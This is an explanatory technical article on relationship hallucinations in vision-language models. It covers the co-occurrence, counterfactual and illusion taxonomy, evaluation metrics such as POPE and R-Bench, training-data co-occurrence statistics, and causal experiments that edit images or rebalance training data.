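# Co-occurrence, counterfactual and illusion relationship hallucinations in vision-language models: how they arise and how to tell them apart

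## The three kinds of wrong claims about relationships

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes an image and text as input and answers in text. Sometimes its answer is fluent and plausible for the type of scene shown, but the image contradicts it. Researchers call this a hallucination. A relationship hallucination is a hallucination about how two things in an image relate. For example, the model may correctly recognise a woman and a hair dryer but state that the woman is drying her hair when she is only holding the dryer.

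*Evaluating and Analyzing Relationship Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) sorts these errors into co-occurrence, counterfactual and illusion hallucinations. The three categories rest on different criteria, so a tester who treats them as mutually exclusive will soon find an error that fits two. Knowing how the models work and what counts as a relationship helps explain why.

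### How the models are built

Most vision-language models have an image encoder, which turns the picture into lists of numbers, and a language model, which produces the answer. A small module between them converts the encoder's numbers into a form the language model accepts.

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) described LLaVA, an early open model whose steps are easy to follow. Its encoder, CLIP, produces a grid of features, one list of numbers for each patch of the picture. The connecting module multiplies each list by a matrix to make it the same length as the lists that represent words in the language model. The patches and words then form one sequence. The language model builds the answer token by token, computing a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the image, the question and the answer so far.

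Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. They first fitted only the matrix, on 595,000 pictures with captions, then trained the matrix and the language model together on 158,000 samples of conversation, description and reasoning about images. A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote those samples without access to the pictures. It worked from captions and from the names and coordinates of objects in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. For one picture of people and luggage around a car, GPT-4 wrote that three people were working together to pack the car. The coordinates show where the people are, but GPT-4 inferred, plausibly, from the captions that all three were packing. LLaVA therefore learned to describe relationships partly from GPT-4's guesses.

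Newer models keep the same layout. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes an encoder, a two-layer connector that merges each two-by-two block of features into one token, and a language model with up to 235 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The parts can differ greatly in size. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) reports joining a 400-million-parameter encoder to a 743-billion-parameter language model by training only a 50-million-parameter connector.

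According to *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), most developers start from a pretrained encoder, but the makers of Kimi K3 trained theirs from scratch alongside the language model, and some recent models have no encoder and feed patches of pixels directly into the language model. In the paper's own comparison, at equal training compute, the models without an encoder did worse on questions about images.

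Two features of the usual design matter for relationships. The language model has expectations learned from a great deal of text before it receives a picture, and the encoder loses visual detail. According to *From Pixels to Words* (2026), encoders such as CLIP learn mainly to match images with text, so they keep the general meaning of a picture and discard texture, local geometry and fine spatial structure. Those details can be what distinguishes a hand gripping another from one merely lying in front of it.

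### Objects, attributes and relationships

Researchers write a relationship as a triplet of subject, relation and object, such as (man, rides, bike). The order matters, since (dog, chases, cat) and (cat, chases, dog) describe different scenes.

The triplet helps separate relationship errors from object and attribute errors. A model makes an object error when it mentions a bike that isn't there. It makes an attribute error when it gets a property of one thing wrong, such as calling a red bike blue. In a relationship error, both things are present but the model gets the relation between them wrong. *RelCheck* (2026) gives the example of a man who is standing beside a horse, but the model says he is riding it.

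Wu, Chung and colleagues (2024) define the distinction formally in *Unified Triplet-Level Hallucination Evaluation for Large Vision-Language Models*. Let V be the set of objects in the picture and E the set of relations among them. A claimed triplet (v₁, e, v₂) is an object hallucination if v₁ or v₂ is missing from V, and a relation hallucination if both objects are in V but e is missing from E. If the objects and the relation all occur in the picture, but not in that combination, they call the claim a "prediction error" and count it separately.

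That last clause matters when comparing results. Suppose a picture shows a woman riding a horse and a man standing next to it. The claim that the man is riding the horse is not a relation hallucination under the formal definition, because the man, the horse and the riding relation all occur in the picture. It is one under the broader definition given at the start, because the scene contradicts it. The broader definition suits testing better, since a question about the wrong rider tests whether a model has understood who is doing what. Relationship errors are common even on the narrower count. *Geo3R* (2026) cites a relation hallucination rate of 24.8% for LLaVA-1.5, a later version of LLaVA, against 12.4% for objects.

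### What Wu and colleagues distinguished

Wu and colleagues built R-Bench, a benchmark of 11,651 yes/no questions about relationships in photographs, and linked most of the models' errors to co-occurrence. For the other two kinds, counterfactual and illusion, they collected about 20 images from the web and wrote questions whose correct answer is always "no".

A *co-occurrence hallucination* is a wrong claim about a relationship that reflects a pairing common in the training data. In the R-Bench paper's example, LLaVA was shown a picture of a person holding a hair dryer without using it, and answered that the person was drying her hair. The paper suggests that this happens because related relationships often appear together in the captions behind the tuning data, so one prompts the model to produce the other. It divides co-occurrence hallucinations into three subtypes, according to whether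 the pairing is between two relationships, a subject and a relationship, or a relationship and an object. *ChainMPQ* (2025) describes R-Bench by these subtypes alone, so readers who see that description first may mistake them for the three main kinds of relationship hallucination.

A *counterfactual hallucination* is a wrong claim that follows common sense even though the image plainly shows an exception. Wu and colleagues reasoned that a language model contains plenty of common-sense knowledge, and they wanted to find out whether that knowledge would override an image. When they showed a model a picture of a motorcycle with only one wheel and asked whether it had two, the model said yes.

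An *illusion hallucination* is a wrong claim that matches how the flat image looks but contradicts what the context shows. In one example, two men seem to be holding hands. They are actually apart in space, which a human viewer can work out from the surroundings, but the model answered that one was holding the other's hand.

### Why one error can carry two labels

"Co-occurrence" refers to a cause in the training data, which nobody can see by inspecting the image. "Counterfactual" describes an image whose content breaks common sense, which a person can check without running any model. "Illusion" describes an image that looks different from the actual scene it shows.

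These criteria are of such different sorts that the same error can meet more than one of them. In the motorcycle example, a wrong "yes" follows a frequent pairing as much as it follows common sense, because pictures and captions of motorcycles overwhelmingly involve two wheels. It is hard to say what a language model's common sense would consist of other than regularities in its training data.

The overlap has already produced conflicting labels. *ReactBench* (Zhou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) aims to sort hallucinations by cause. To test co-occurrence bias, Zhou and colleagues chose frequent triplets, erased one of the two objects from a photograph and asked about the missing object. They put a picture of a skateboard without wheels in this category, while Wu and colleagues label a similar picture, a motorcycle missing a wheel, as counterfactual. Zhou and colleagues use a separate category,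 "language priors", for altered attributes, such as a squirrel with quills instead of fur. Both kinds of picture are still difficult for open models. Qwen3VL-32B-Instruct answered 64.5% of the questions about erased objects correctly and 55.4% of those about altered attributes.

Illusion can overlap with co-occurrence too. A man standing behind a horse may, from some angles, seem to sit in the saddle. The picture then looks like "riding", which is also a common relation between men and horses. If a model answers that he is riding, we can't tell from the answer alone whether the error came from the man's apparent position, the frequency of the relation, or both.

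Wu and colleagues list the lack of an "effective classification standard" for questions about relationship hallucination as one limitation of their work.

The motorcycle example also hardly concerns a relationship. The triplet (motorcycle, has, wheel) is true of the picture, and the model got only the number of wheels wrong. *RelCheck* places counts under attributes, and *HalluScope* (2026) separates "numerical attribute" errors from errors about spatial relations. Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection*, place the number of objects at the object level and relationships at the scene level. The motorcycle error would not count as a relationship error under any of these schemes. A picture of a horse sitting on a man's back, with the question of whether the man is riding the horse, would violate common sense just as much and would concern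 a relationship.

The word "counterfactual" also has other uses in this literature. In *Towards a Systematic Evaluation of Hallucinations in Large-Vision Language Models*, Seth, Manocha and Agarwal (2024) apply it to questions that pose a hypothetical. Their benchmark, HALLUCINOGEN, includes prompts such as "What if we removed the car from the image?", asked about a picture that has no car. The picture can be ordinary, and a model that answers as if the car were there makes an object error. *Antidote* (2025) likewise uses the term "counterfactual presupposition questions" for questions that take for granted something the image does not contain. A model's score on either sort of question is little indication of how it handles a one-wheeled motorcycle, so a tester who reads "counterfactual accuracy" in a results table should first check what "counterfactual" refers to.

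### An account in terms of odds

Simple arithmetic illustrates how three wrong "yes" answers can arise in different ways. We shouldn't expect to find the two quantities below stored inside a vision-language model, which computes token probabilities through many layers of mixed text and image features.

Odds of 3:1 for "yes" mean that "yes" is three times as probable as "no", which is a probability of 75%. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then takes this form:

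odds of "yes" = prior odds × strength of the image evidence as the model reads it

The prior is the answer the model would predict before processing the image. The strength of the evidence is the ratio of how likely the image, as the model encodes it, would be if the true answer were "yes" to how likely it would be if the true answer were "no". A ratio of 1:3 counts against "yes", and 20:1 counts strongly for it. All the numbers in the table are invented.

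| Question | Prior odds | Image evidence | Odds of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the woman with the hair dryer drying her hair? | 9:1 | 1:3 | 3:1 |
| Does the motorcycle have two wheels? | 999:1 | 1:50 | about 20:1 |
| Is the man holding another man's hand? | 1:4 | 20:1 | 5:1 |

In the hair dryer example, the model's prior favors drying, and the picture provides only weak evidence against it, perhaps because the angle of the dryer is a small detail. The motorcycle picture provides much stronger evidence, 50 to 1 against two wheels, but the model still gets it wrong because overturning a prior of 999 to 1 would take evidence stronger than 999 to 1. In the hands example, the model's prior correctly reflects that most pairs of men in photographs are not holding hands, so the error comes from misreading the picture.

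If the prior were 1:1 and nothing else changed, the odds would be 1:3 for the hair dryer and 1:50 for the motorcycle, so both answers would be a correct "no". The odds for the hands would be 20:1, worse than before. Reading the image better while keeping the original priors would have different effects. If the evidence about the hands went from 20:1 to 1:20, the answer would become a firm "no", at 1:80. Doubling the strength of the evidence about the motorcycle, to 1:100, would still leave the odds near 10:1 for "yes".

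So the account separates illusion quite sharply from co-occurrence and counterfactual hallucinations, but it does much less to separate those two from each other. In both, a prior in favour of "yes" outweighs correct but weak evidence. The motorcycle's prior is more lopsided, but that is a difference of degree and depends on the numbers chosen. The odds don't show whether an expectation came from a frequent pairing or from common sense.

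*HallusionBench* (2024) makes a similar distinction between "language hallucination", a conclusion drawn without visual input, and "visual illusion", a misinterpretation of visual input. "Visual illusion" is broader than Wu and colleagues' "illusion" because it also covers misreadings of pictures that would not deceive anyone.

The split into two factors hides the fact that the expectation of drying can come from either the question or the image. The question in the table mentions the hair dryer, so the expectation can exist before the model processes the image. If the question were only "Is the woman drying her hair?", the expectation would arise once the model recognised the dryer in her hand, and a test that removes the image would also remove the expectation.

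### Counting the answers

Most tests of relationship hallucination use yes/no questions, a format that comes from the study of object errors. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced POPE, a method that asks models whether a given object is in the image, with equal numbers of present and absent objects. Wu and colleagues adopted POPE's measures.

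Every answer falls into one of four groups. A true positive (TP) is a correct "yes", a true negative (TN) is a correct "no", a false positive (FP) is a wrong "yes", and a false negative (FN) is a wrong "no". The hallucinations are among the false positives, because there the model has affirmed something the picture does not show. The first four formulas below are standard, and are written as Chen and colleagues give them.

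| Measure | Formula | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all answers | share of all answers that are right |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | share of "yes" answers that are right |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | share of true relationships that the model affirms |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | harmonic mean of precision and recall |
| Yes ratio | (TP + FP) / all answers | share of answers that are "yes" |

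Suppose a model answers "yes" to 90 of 100 questions whose right answer is "yes" and to 60 of 100 whose right answer is "no". Its accuracy is 65%, precision 60%, recall 90%, F1 72% and yes ratio 75%. The F1 sounds respectable even though the model affirmed 60 of the 100 relationships that were not there.

The extreme case has actually occurred. Li and colleagues found that one early model, MultiModal-GPT, answered "yes" to every question in two of their three test sets. It scored 50% for accuracy and 66.67% for F1 without telling one picture from another. (Their one-line description of recall ties it to the questions whose answer is "no". The figures follow the standard formula all the same: MultiModal-GPT's recall is 100%, which would be impossible if recall measured success on the "no" questions.)

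Yes bias is a tendency to answer "yes" regardless of the question or image. Later models still have it. *VaPR* (2025) reports that versions of LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL leaned towards "yes" even when "no" was correct, and *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) observes that the bias appears in many kinds of yes/no tasks and that its causes have been little studied. In the odds account, it would multiply the odds of "yes" by an extra factor on every question. A factor of 4:1 would turn odds of 1:2, a correct "no", into 2:1, a wrong "yes" caused by the bias rather than by the question or image.

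A high yes ratio suggests yes bias but does not prove it. In the POPE results, the model InstructBLIP answered "yes" to 55% of the questions when the absent objects were chosen at random, 63% when they were common in the whole collection, and 69% when they were objects that often accompany the ones in the picture. In all three tests, the question wording was the same and "yes" was the correct answer half the time. A fixed tendency to agree would have raised all three figures equally, so the rise from 55% to 69% came from the choice of absent objects, and therefore from the model's learned associations between them and the objects in the picture.

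## Measuring which relationships occur together in training data, and whether that causes errors

People have labelled the objects in COCO's pictures, so it is easy to list which ones often appear together. Relationships take more work because a tester has to extract them from captions before counting them. To find out whether "riding" is a model's default for a man and a bike, the tester then has to check whether the model's mistakes follow the counts.

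### From captions to conditional probabilities

Wu and colleagues ran a scene-graph parser, which turns sentences into triplets, over the COCO captions. From "a man riding a bike past a shop", such a parser would extract (man, ride, bike) and (bike, past, shop). They chose COCO because most of the models they tested were tuned on data derived from its captions.

The remaining steps are counting and division. Suppose the captions of 300 pictures each mention one relation between a man and either a bike or a shopping cart. The counts below are invented.

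| Relation | Bike | Shopping cart | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| riding | 160 | 5 | 165 |
| pushing | 10 | 85 | 95 |
| standing next to | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Total | 200 | 100 | 300 |

The conditional probability of riding, given a bike, is the number of pictures with a man riding a bike divided by the number of pictures with a bike:

P(riding | bike) = 160 / 200 = 80%

P(pushing | bike) is 10/200, or 5%. The order of the terms matters. P(bike | riding), the chance of a bike given that someone is riding, is 160/165, or 97%. A tester who wants to know which relationship a model is likely to predict from a bike needs P(riding | bike) instead.

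A relation can also have a high conditional probability just because it is common everywhere. Riding accounts for 55% of all the pictures in the table, so the presence of a bike raises its probability only by a factor of 1.45. The logarithm of this factor is the pair's pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(riding, bike) = log [ P(riding, bike) / (P(riding) × P(bike)) ]

A PMI of zero means that a relationship and an object occur together as often as chance would predict. "Standing next to" is three times as common with bikes as "pushing" is, but it occurs with them only about 1.1 times as often as chance would predict, so it is barely associated with bikes. The same ratio for "pushing" is 0.16.

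The last step is to ask the model about relationships that the pictures do not show, and to compare how often it wrongly answers "yes" for frequent and rare pairings. Suppose it wrongly says the man is riding the bike in 40 of 100 pictures where he is not riding it, and that he is pushing it in 10 of 100 where he is not pushing it. A general bias toward "yes" would not explain the gap alone. One possible explanation is how often each pairing occurs in the training data.

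Co-occurrence counts depend on whether relationships are counted per picture or per caption. COCO has about five captions for each picture, and one may mention a bat while another mentions the dirt, so two relationships can share a picture without sharing a caption. Captions also record only what people chose to mention, which Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) call reporting bias in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*. People tend to write "a cat and a dog" rather than "a cat left of a dog", because the second phrase implies that the positions matter when nothing in the picture suggests they do.

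### An older result from scene graphs

Before the current models existed, researchers had measured how well counts of which objects and relations occur together predict the relation between two objects. *Neural Motifs* (Zellers, Yatskar and colleagues, 2017) studied scene-graph parsing, the task of listing the objects in a picture and the relations between them. It used Visual Genome, a collection of about 100,000 pictures with hand-made lists of their objects and relations. When only the names of two objects were given, the most frequent relation for that pair was correct 70% of the time, and the five most frequent included the correct one 97% of the time. Knowing the relation gave little help in guessing the objects.

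One baseline uses a detector to name the objects, then looks up the relation that most often joins those names in the training set, without using the image to judge the relation. When the two objects' boxes were also required to overlap, the baseline averaged 40.7% recall over three tasks. The best earlier system, rebuilt with the same detector, averaged 39.3%, and a new network that did use image features for relations averaged 43.6%.

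Most relations in Visual Genome are easy to guess, however. Half are geometric, such as "above" or "behind", and another 41% are possessive, such as "has" or "wearing". Activities such as carrying or eating make up only 8.7%. Much of the 70% therefore comes from predictable relations, such as houses having windows or men wearing shirts, and is weak evidence of how well object names would distinguish riding a bike from walking one. The baseline's success still shows that a model can score well by guessing if the test pictures have the same pairings as the training pictures.

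### The three pairings

Wu and colleagues looked for the same dependence in LLaVA-1.5. They computed conditional probabilities for three kinds of pairing. For one example of each kind, they plotted how often the model hallucinated various relationships, ordered from the most to the least frequently co-occurring.

For pairs of relationships, Wu and colleagues use the example "man swings bat", which often appears with "man stands in dirt" in COCO captions. They report that LLaVA-1.5 was more likely to hallucinate relationships that often accompany "man swings bat" than those that rarely do. They also put the hair dryer error in this group.

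The plot for subjects and relationships uses "bus", but a picture of a cat in a soccer uniform with a ball is more informative. LLaVA wrongly said yes when asked whether a soccer player was kicking a ball, but answered correctly when asked whether a cat was. The picture and the action were the same both times, so the change of noun must have made the difference. That fits the co-occurrence account well, since soccer players kick balls in captions and cats seldom do. But under the formal triplet definition this is an object error, because the picture has no soccer player. The model may also have mistaken the cat in its uniform for the player.

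The third pairing, between relationships and objects, is the one in the invented table. LLaVA had trouble telling riding a bike from walking one, but it could easily tell whether the person was holding a bike or a motorbike. Because it recognised the object and still got the relation wrong, this is the clearest of the three examples of a relationship error.

The plots are weak evidence because they cover one model and one example of each pairing, and they are correlational. A relationship that often accompanies swinging a bat will also tend to look plausible in a picture of someone swinging a bat. For example, there is usually dirt nearby, and it may be hard to tell whether the man is standing in it. Some relationships may also co-occur often just because they are common overall, which PMI would correct for but conditional probability does not.

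The claimed link between these pairings and most errors on R-Bench is also weakened by how the questions were generated. They come partly from relationships found in COCO captions, so the benchmark's false relationships probably lean towards familiar ones. Of R-Bench's 11,335 different triplets, 4,941 appear in COCO captions. A broader check could use the same questions to compare the rate of wrong "yes" answers for those triplets with the rate for the other 6,394.

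### Scarce relation words are not a long tail

Wu and colleagues trace the trouble with bikes to an imbalance in the captions, which mention objects far more than relations.

| COCO captions (591,753) | Object words | Relation words |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 2,130,794 | 764,711 |
| Average per caption | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| Captions with none | 419 | 97,522 |

Some of this imbalance is unavoidable, since a triplet has two objects and only one relation. Even if every relation word joined two object words of its own, the 764,711 relation words would account for only about 1.53 million object words. That leaves at least 600,000 object words, or 28%, that no relation word connects to anything. In addition, 16.5% of captions contain no relation word. Relations are therefore scarce in COCO, but less so than the raw totals suggest.

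Wu and colleagues call this imbalance between relation words and object words a "long-tail distribution", but the term usually describes a single category in which a few members account for most of the occurrences and many others are rare. The 764,711 relation words could be spread evenly over a thousand relations and still be scarce compared with the object words, or they could be plentiful but consist mostly of "on" and "riding".

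Scarce relation words and a long-tailed distribution of relations should lead to different errors. A model that has seen few relation words may never learn to read relations from an image. In the odds account, that weakens the image evidence, and the model should make mistakes in both directions. A long-tailed distribution shifts the prior towards the common relation, so the model should mistake walking a bike for riding it more often than the reverse. The COCO totals are evidence only of scarcity, so evidence for a long tail has to come from the matrices of conditional probabilities or from a count of how often each relation occurs.

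Song, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *From Head to Tail*, counted objects and object pairs in LLaVA-1.5's tuning data, but they did not count relations. The rarest 98% of objects corresponded to 10% of the training examples, and the rarest 92.7% of object pairs to 25%.

Kamath and colleagues measured how rare spatial relations are in several datasets by searching for expressions such as "right of" and checking samples by hand. They estimated that 0.1% of the entries in LAION-2B, a collection of web captions, actually describe a visible spatial relation, compared with 3.7% in COCO and 4.7% in LLaVA-1.5's training data. These figures depend heavily on which expressions are counted. Wu and colleagues found far more in COCO, 159,649 spatial phrases or 27 for every 100 captions, presumably because they included words that Kamath and colleagues left out.

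The scarcity of spatial language also depends on the instructions given to caption writers. Kamath and colleagues had people describe the same 100 COCO pictures under different instructions. Eight captions contained spatial language under COCO's original instructions, compared with 17 under LLaVA's, which ask for relative positions.

Scarce spatial language in training data was associated with poor results in some models. On a test with four possible positions (on, under, left of, right of), where guessing gives 25%, the CLIP models scored between 26% and 31%, and making them larger did not help. The larger version of LLaVA-1.5 scored 62%. But Qwen2-VL, a later model with only 7 billion parameters, scored 98%. Its training data is not public, so we can't tell whether it had more spatial captions or learned the relations in some other way. In either case, a finding about scarcity in COCO may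 not apply to a model trained on different data.

### Familiar and unfamiliar objects

R-Bench's photographs come from nocaps, which groups its pictures by how familiar their objects would be to a model trained on COCO. In-domain pictures contain only COCO's object classes, out-of-domain pictures contain only new ones, and near-domain pictures contain both. Comparing error rates across these groups is a weak test of whether pairings learned from COCO cause the errors, because two effects could push the rates in opposite directions and the co-occurrence account doesn't predict which is larger. Learned pairings could make wrong "yes" answers more common in-domain, where the model has had the chance to learn what usually appears with each object. But a model may also recognize unfamiliar objects less well and rely more on its expectations, which would make wrong "yes" answers more common out-of-domain.

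The appendix to the R-Bench paper gives scores for each group. The table shows accuracy on image-level questions, which ask whether a relationship occurs anywhere in the picture. The figures in brackets, calculated from the published accuracy, recall and yes ratio, show roughly how often the model answered "yes" when the correct answer was "no".

| Model | In-domain | Near-domain | Out-of-domain |
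|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 67.1% (63%) | 69.9% (59%) | 66.2% (66%) |
| InstructBLIP | 67.4% (65%) | 67.7% (63%) | 65.4% (66%) |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 68.1% (55%) | 72.4% (49%) | 70.3% (50%) |
| Qwen-VL | 78.9% (23%) | 77.9% (30%) | 75.5% (33%) |

The models show no common pattern. mPLUG-Owl2 gave somewhat more wrong "yes" answers in-domain, which fits the simple prediction, but Qwen-VL gave fewer. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP did about as badly on familiar objects as on new ones.

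These scores are weak evidence in any case. InstructBLIP's in-domain accuracy, precision, recall and yes ratio are all consistent with a set of just 144 questions, and with so few, chance alone could move the accuracy by about 8 points either way. Every model also scores lower in each of the three groups than on the whole benchmark (LLaVA-1.5, for instance, gets 71.2% overall). That should not happen if the groups together make up the benchmark, so the appendix scores probably come from a different set of questions.

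### Later evidence on frequency

*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (Qu and Xie, 2025) is the most direct recent study of pairing frequency. Qu and Xie computed PMI for pairs of words in LAION-400M, a set of 400 million captioned images. They then tested a CLIP encoder trained on that set with 200,000 generated images, each combining an object for CLIP to name with a second item. The correlation between the pair's PMI and CLIP's accuracy was 0.97, and accuracy was 14 points higher for the top 5% of PMI values than for the bottom 5%.

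The generated pictures might have been strange in ways that correlated with PMI, so the researchers also pasted small images of other objects into real photographs. The correlation fell to 0.75, and the gap was 10 points.

Qu and Xie then trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 on top of a larger CLIP encoder that had also been trained on LAION-400M, so they knew exactly which captions the encoder had learned from. On open-ended questions about photographs, accuracy rose with the average PMI of the words in the question and answer (r = 0.62), with a 15-point gap between the top and bottom of the PMI range. The words include verbs, so "Who is wearing glasses?" with the answer "woman" gives the set wear, glasses, woman. Including verbs brings the method closer to measuring relationships, but an unordered set of words does not distinguish a dog chasing a cat from a cat chasing a dog.

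The standard LLaVA-1.5, whose encoder OpenAI trained on private data, showed nearly the same correlation with the LAION counts. This suggests that testers can use public captions in place of training data that nobody outside OpenAI can inspect.

Qu and Xie also found that the model answered "yes" more often to yes/no questions whose words had higher PMI (r = 0.77). They conclude that the model answers "yes" to frequent pairings whatever the image shows. However, this correlation covers only questions whose correct answer is "yes", where a higher rate could equally mean that the model recognises common combinations better. The rate would also have to rise with PMI on questions whose correct answer is "no" to show a yes bias.

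Wu and colleagues found more errors for frequent pairings, while Qu and Xie found more for rare ones. Song and colleagues also found that LLaVA-1.5's failures on two benchmarks tended to involve rarer objects and pairs than its correct answers did. But Wu and colleagues measured how common the false claim was, while Qu and Xie mostly measured how common the combination in the picture and the true answer was. Errors would rise with both frequent false claims and rare true pairings if a model did worst when the picture shows a rare pairing and the question is about a frequent one, as when a man is walking his bike and the question is whether he is riding it.

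In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) selected photographs whose objects had each appeared in a CLIP model's training data but never all together. When the models had to find the right picture for a caption, they did about as well on these new combinations as on familiar ones. How often each object had appeared in the training data predicted success, regardless of which objects it had appeared with. The task was more lenient than Qu and Xie's, since the right picture only had to be among the top ten, and it covered tangible objects but not actions. Still, the result means that an analysis of pairings has to control for the frequency of the individual words, or it may attribute to the pairing an effect caused by a rare noun.

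### Changing the picture

Correlations don't show whether the pairing causes the error. *Causal-HalBench* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to test this by editing images. Its causal model contains the image X, the question Q, the answer Y and a co-occurrence bias C. Ideally, only X and Q would influence Y. But C influences both the image, because objects that often occur together tend to appear in the same picture, and the answer, because the vision-language model has learned to expect them together. X and Y may therefore be correlated through C (X ← C → Y). To remove the influence of C on X, the paper intervenes on the image, written do(X = edited image), so that it no longer follows the usual pairings.

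They replaced one object in a COCO photograph with something that rarely appears alongside the others, such as a bear in place of a person on skis. They used Google's Gemini model to choose a suitable replacement from a list of such objects and an image generator to paint it in, then discarded poor results by hand. This gave 1,387 edited pictures from 757 originals, and 9,709 picture-question pairs.

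Each question asks whether a particular object is in the picture. The object is either one that stayed (the skis), the new one (the bear), or an absent one that often appears with the removed object (a snowboard). Xu and colleagues report three measures, the first two in percentage points and the last in per cent.

| Model | Accuracy lost on the object that stayed | Accuracy gained on the absent object | New object missed |
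|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 4.5 | 1.1 | 6.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 3.6 | 0.2 | 14.4 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 5.4 | 10.2 | 7.4 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 14.9 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 2.8 | 7.1 | 29.3 |
| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 3.8 | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.8 | 0.5 | 27.3 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 1.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8.1 | 0.3 | 21.4 |

Removing the person made all nine models worse at detecting the skis, as the account predicts. But missing the skis is a wrong "no", whereas a hallucination is a wrong "yes", which only the middle column measures. Removing the person made Kimi-VL and InternVL2.5 noticeably less likely to report a snowboard that wasn't there. For the other seven models, the change was under 3 points.

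The last column is harder to interpret because it has no "before" figure for comparison. Xu and colleagues suggest that newer models such as Qwen2.5-VL may be more prone to these associations, perhaps because they were trained on more data. But Qwen2.5-VL also missed 30% of the ordinary objects in the unedited photographs, so its 27% for the inserted objects may only reflect a general tendency to answer "no". InternVL2.5 is a better example of the effect, since it missed 11% of the ordinary objects and 29% of the inserted ones.

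Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the editing can leave visible flaws or damage nearby objects. They used CLIP to check that the edited region resembled the new object more than the old one, which shows that the replacement worked but not that the rest of the picture was undamaged. Control edits that replaced the person with something that appears with skis equally often would have shown how much editing itself lowers accuracy.

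The larger limit is that every question, like the erased-object questions of Zhou and colleagues, is about whether an object is present. There is some evidence that results for objects don't carry over to relationships. *Attention at Rest Stays at Rest* (2026) describes an experiment that made LLaVA-1.5 give more weight to the image. Its F1 on POPE's object questions rose steadily, by 3.11 points. But its score on Reefknot, a benchmark for relation hallucinations, improved a little at mild settings and then fell back to about where it started.

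### Changing the training data

Testing a model on an edited picture can show that it relies on an association, but not that the association came from frequent pairings in its training data. Establishing the source requires changing the data and retraining the model.

Song and colleagues rebalanced LLaVA-1.5's tuning data by thinning out the most frequent objects, object pairs, words and question types and adding synthetic examples of rare ones. The retrained model's average over eleven benchmarks rose by 2.28 points. Its score rose only from 87.2 to 87.4 on POPE, where models are known to answer "yes" wrongly when asked about absent objects that often appear alongside those in the image. This is some evidence against the idea that pairings in the tuning data cause these errors, although the image encoder and the language model had already learned many pairings before tuning. By contrast,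 the earlier *HalluciDoctor* (2023) found that adding examples to balance the object pairs in the tuning data made models more resistant to hallucination.

Qu and Xie fine-tuned CLIP on photographs with pasted objects, and the accuracy gap between common and rare pairs shrank from 10 points to 1 on new pictures of the same kind. The fine-tuning made almost no difference on their fully generated pictures, so the model had apparently learned to handle pasted objects rather than unusual pairings in general.

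Kamath and colleagues tested whether a scarcity of counting examples in training data causes counting errors. They trained LLaVA-1.5 on about 26,000 further examples, 39% of which involved counting, and its counting accuracy rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. With the same number of further examples in the usual mix, it rose to 50.7%.

None of these experiments changed how often a relation accompanies an object and then measured relationship errors. A direct test would train two copies of a model on equal numbers of pictures of people with bikes, drawn from the same set. Riding a bike would be four times as common as walking one in the first copy's training data, and the ratio would be reversed for the second. If these frequencies cause the errors, each copy should mistake the rarer relation for the more common one.

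## Writing questions that catch co-occurrence errors

Few testers can afford to train a model twice, so most look for co-occurrence errors by asking about relationships that a picture does not show. The meaning of a wrong "yes" depends on which false relationship they choose. A model can reject an absurd relationship without using the picture, and it may accept a familiar one because it is familiar. R-Bench is a good place to start because its false relationships are based on COCO captions.

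### Building R-Bench's questions

Wu and colleagues took R-Bench's pictures from the validation set of nocaps, which has 4,500 photographs with ten captions each. Earlier relationship benchmarks used photographs that COCO shares with Visual Genome. Many models train on Visual Genome, so they could have trained on the test pictures. This is less likely with nocaps, which researchers mostly use to test captioning. The relationships are still familiar, since 739 of the 791 relations in R-Bench's questions also appear in COCO captions. A co-occurrence test needs both new pictures and familiar relationships, because it has to show whether associations learned in training carry over to scenes the model has not memorised.

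The researchers parsed each picture's ten captions into triplets, then looked up every COCO triplet that shares two of its three elements with a triplet from the captions. A picture of a man pushing a bike would bring up (man, ride, bike), (woman, push, bike) and (man, push, cart). They gave the captions and these "relationship seeds" to a language model, the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which wrote yes/no questions. They instructed it to focus on relationships and leave out nonsensical false ones.

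A false question made this way is usually close to what the image shows and uses wording that COCO's caption writers have used elsewhere, so it suits a co-occurrence test. But only some of the seeds change the relation. If the man is pushing a bike and the model agrees that he is pushing a cart, it has made an object error under the formal triplet definition. R-Bench's published statistics do not separate questions that change the object from those that change the relation, so its scores mix the two.

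The language model worked from text alone and wrote many bad questions. People removed those that had typing errors, were not about a relationship, had a wrong or undecidable answer, or named a different object from the one marked in the picture. This took about two weeks and left 11,651 of the 24,897 questions, or 47%. Anyone generating questions from captions should expect to discard about half of them.

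"Yes" is the right answer to 5,134 of the 7,883 remaining image-level questions and to 2,896 of the 3,768 remaining instance-level questions, which ask about two objects marked in the picture. A model that always said "yes" would score 65% on the image-level questions and 77% on the instance-level ones. Wu and colleagues therefore averaged scores over five random subsets with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers.

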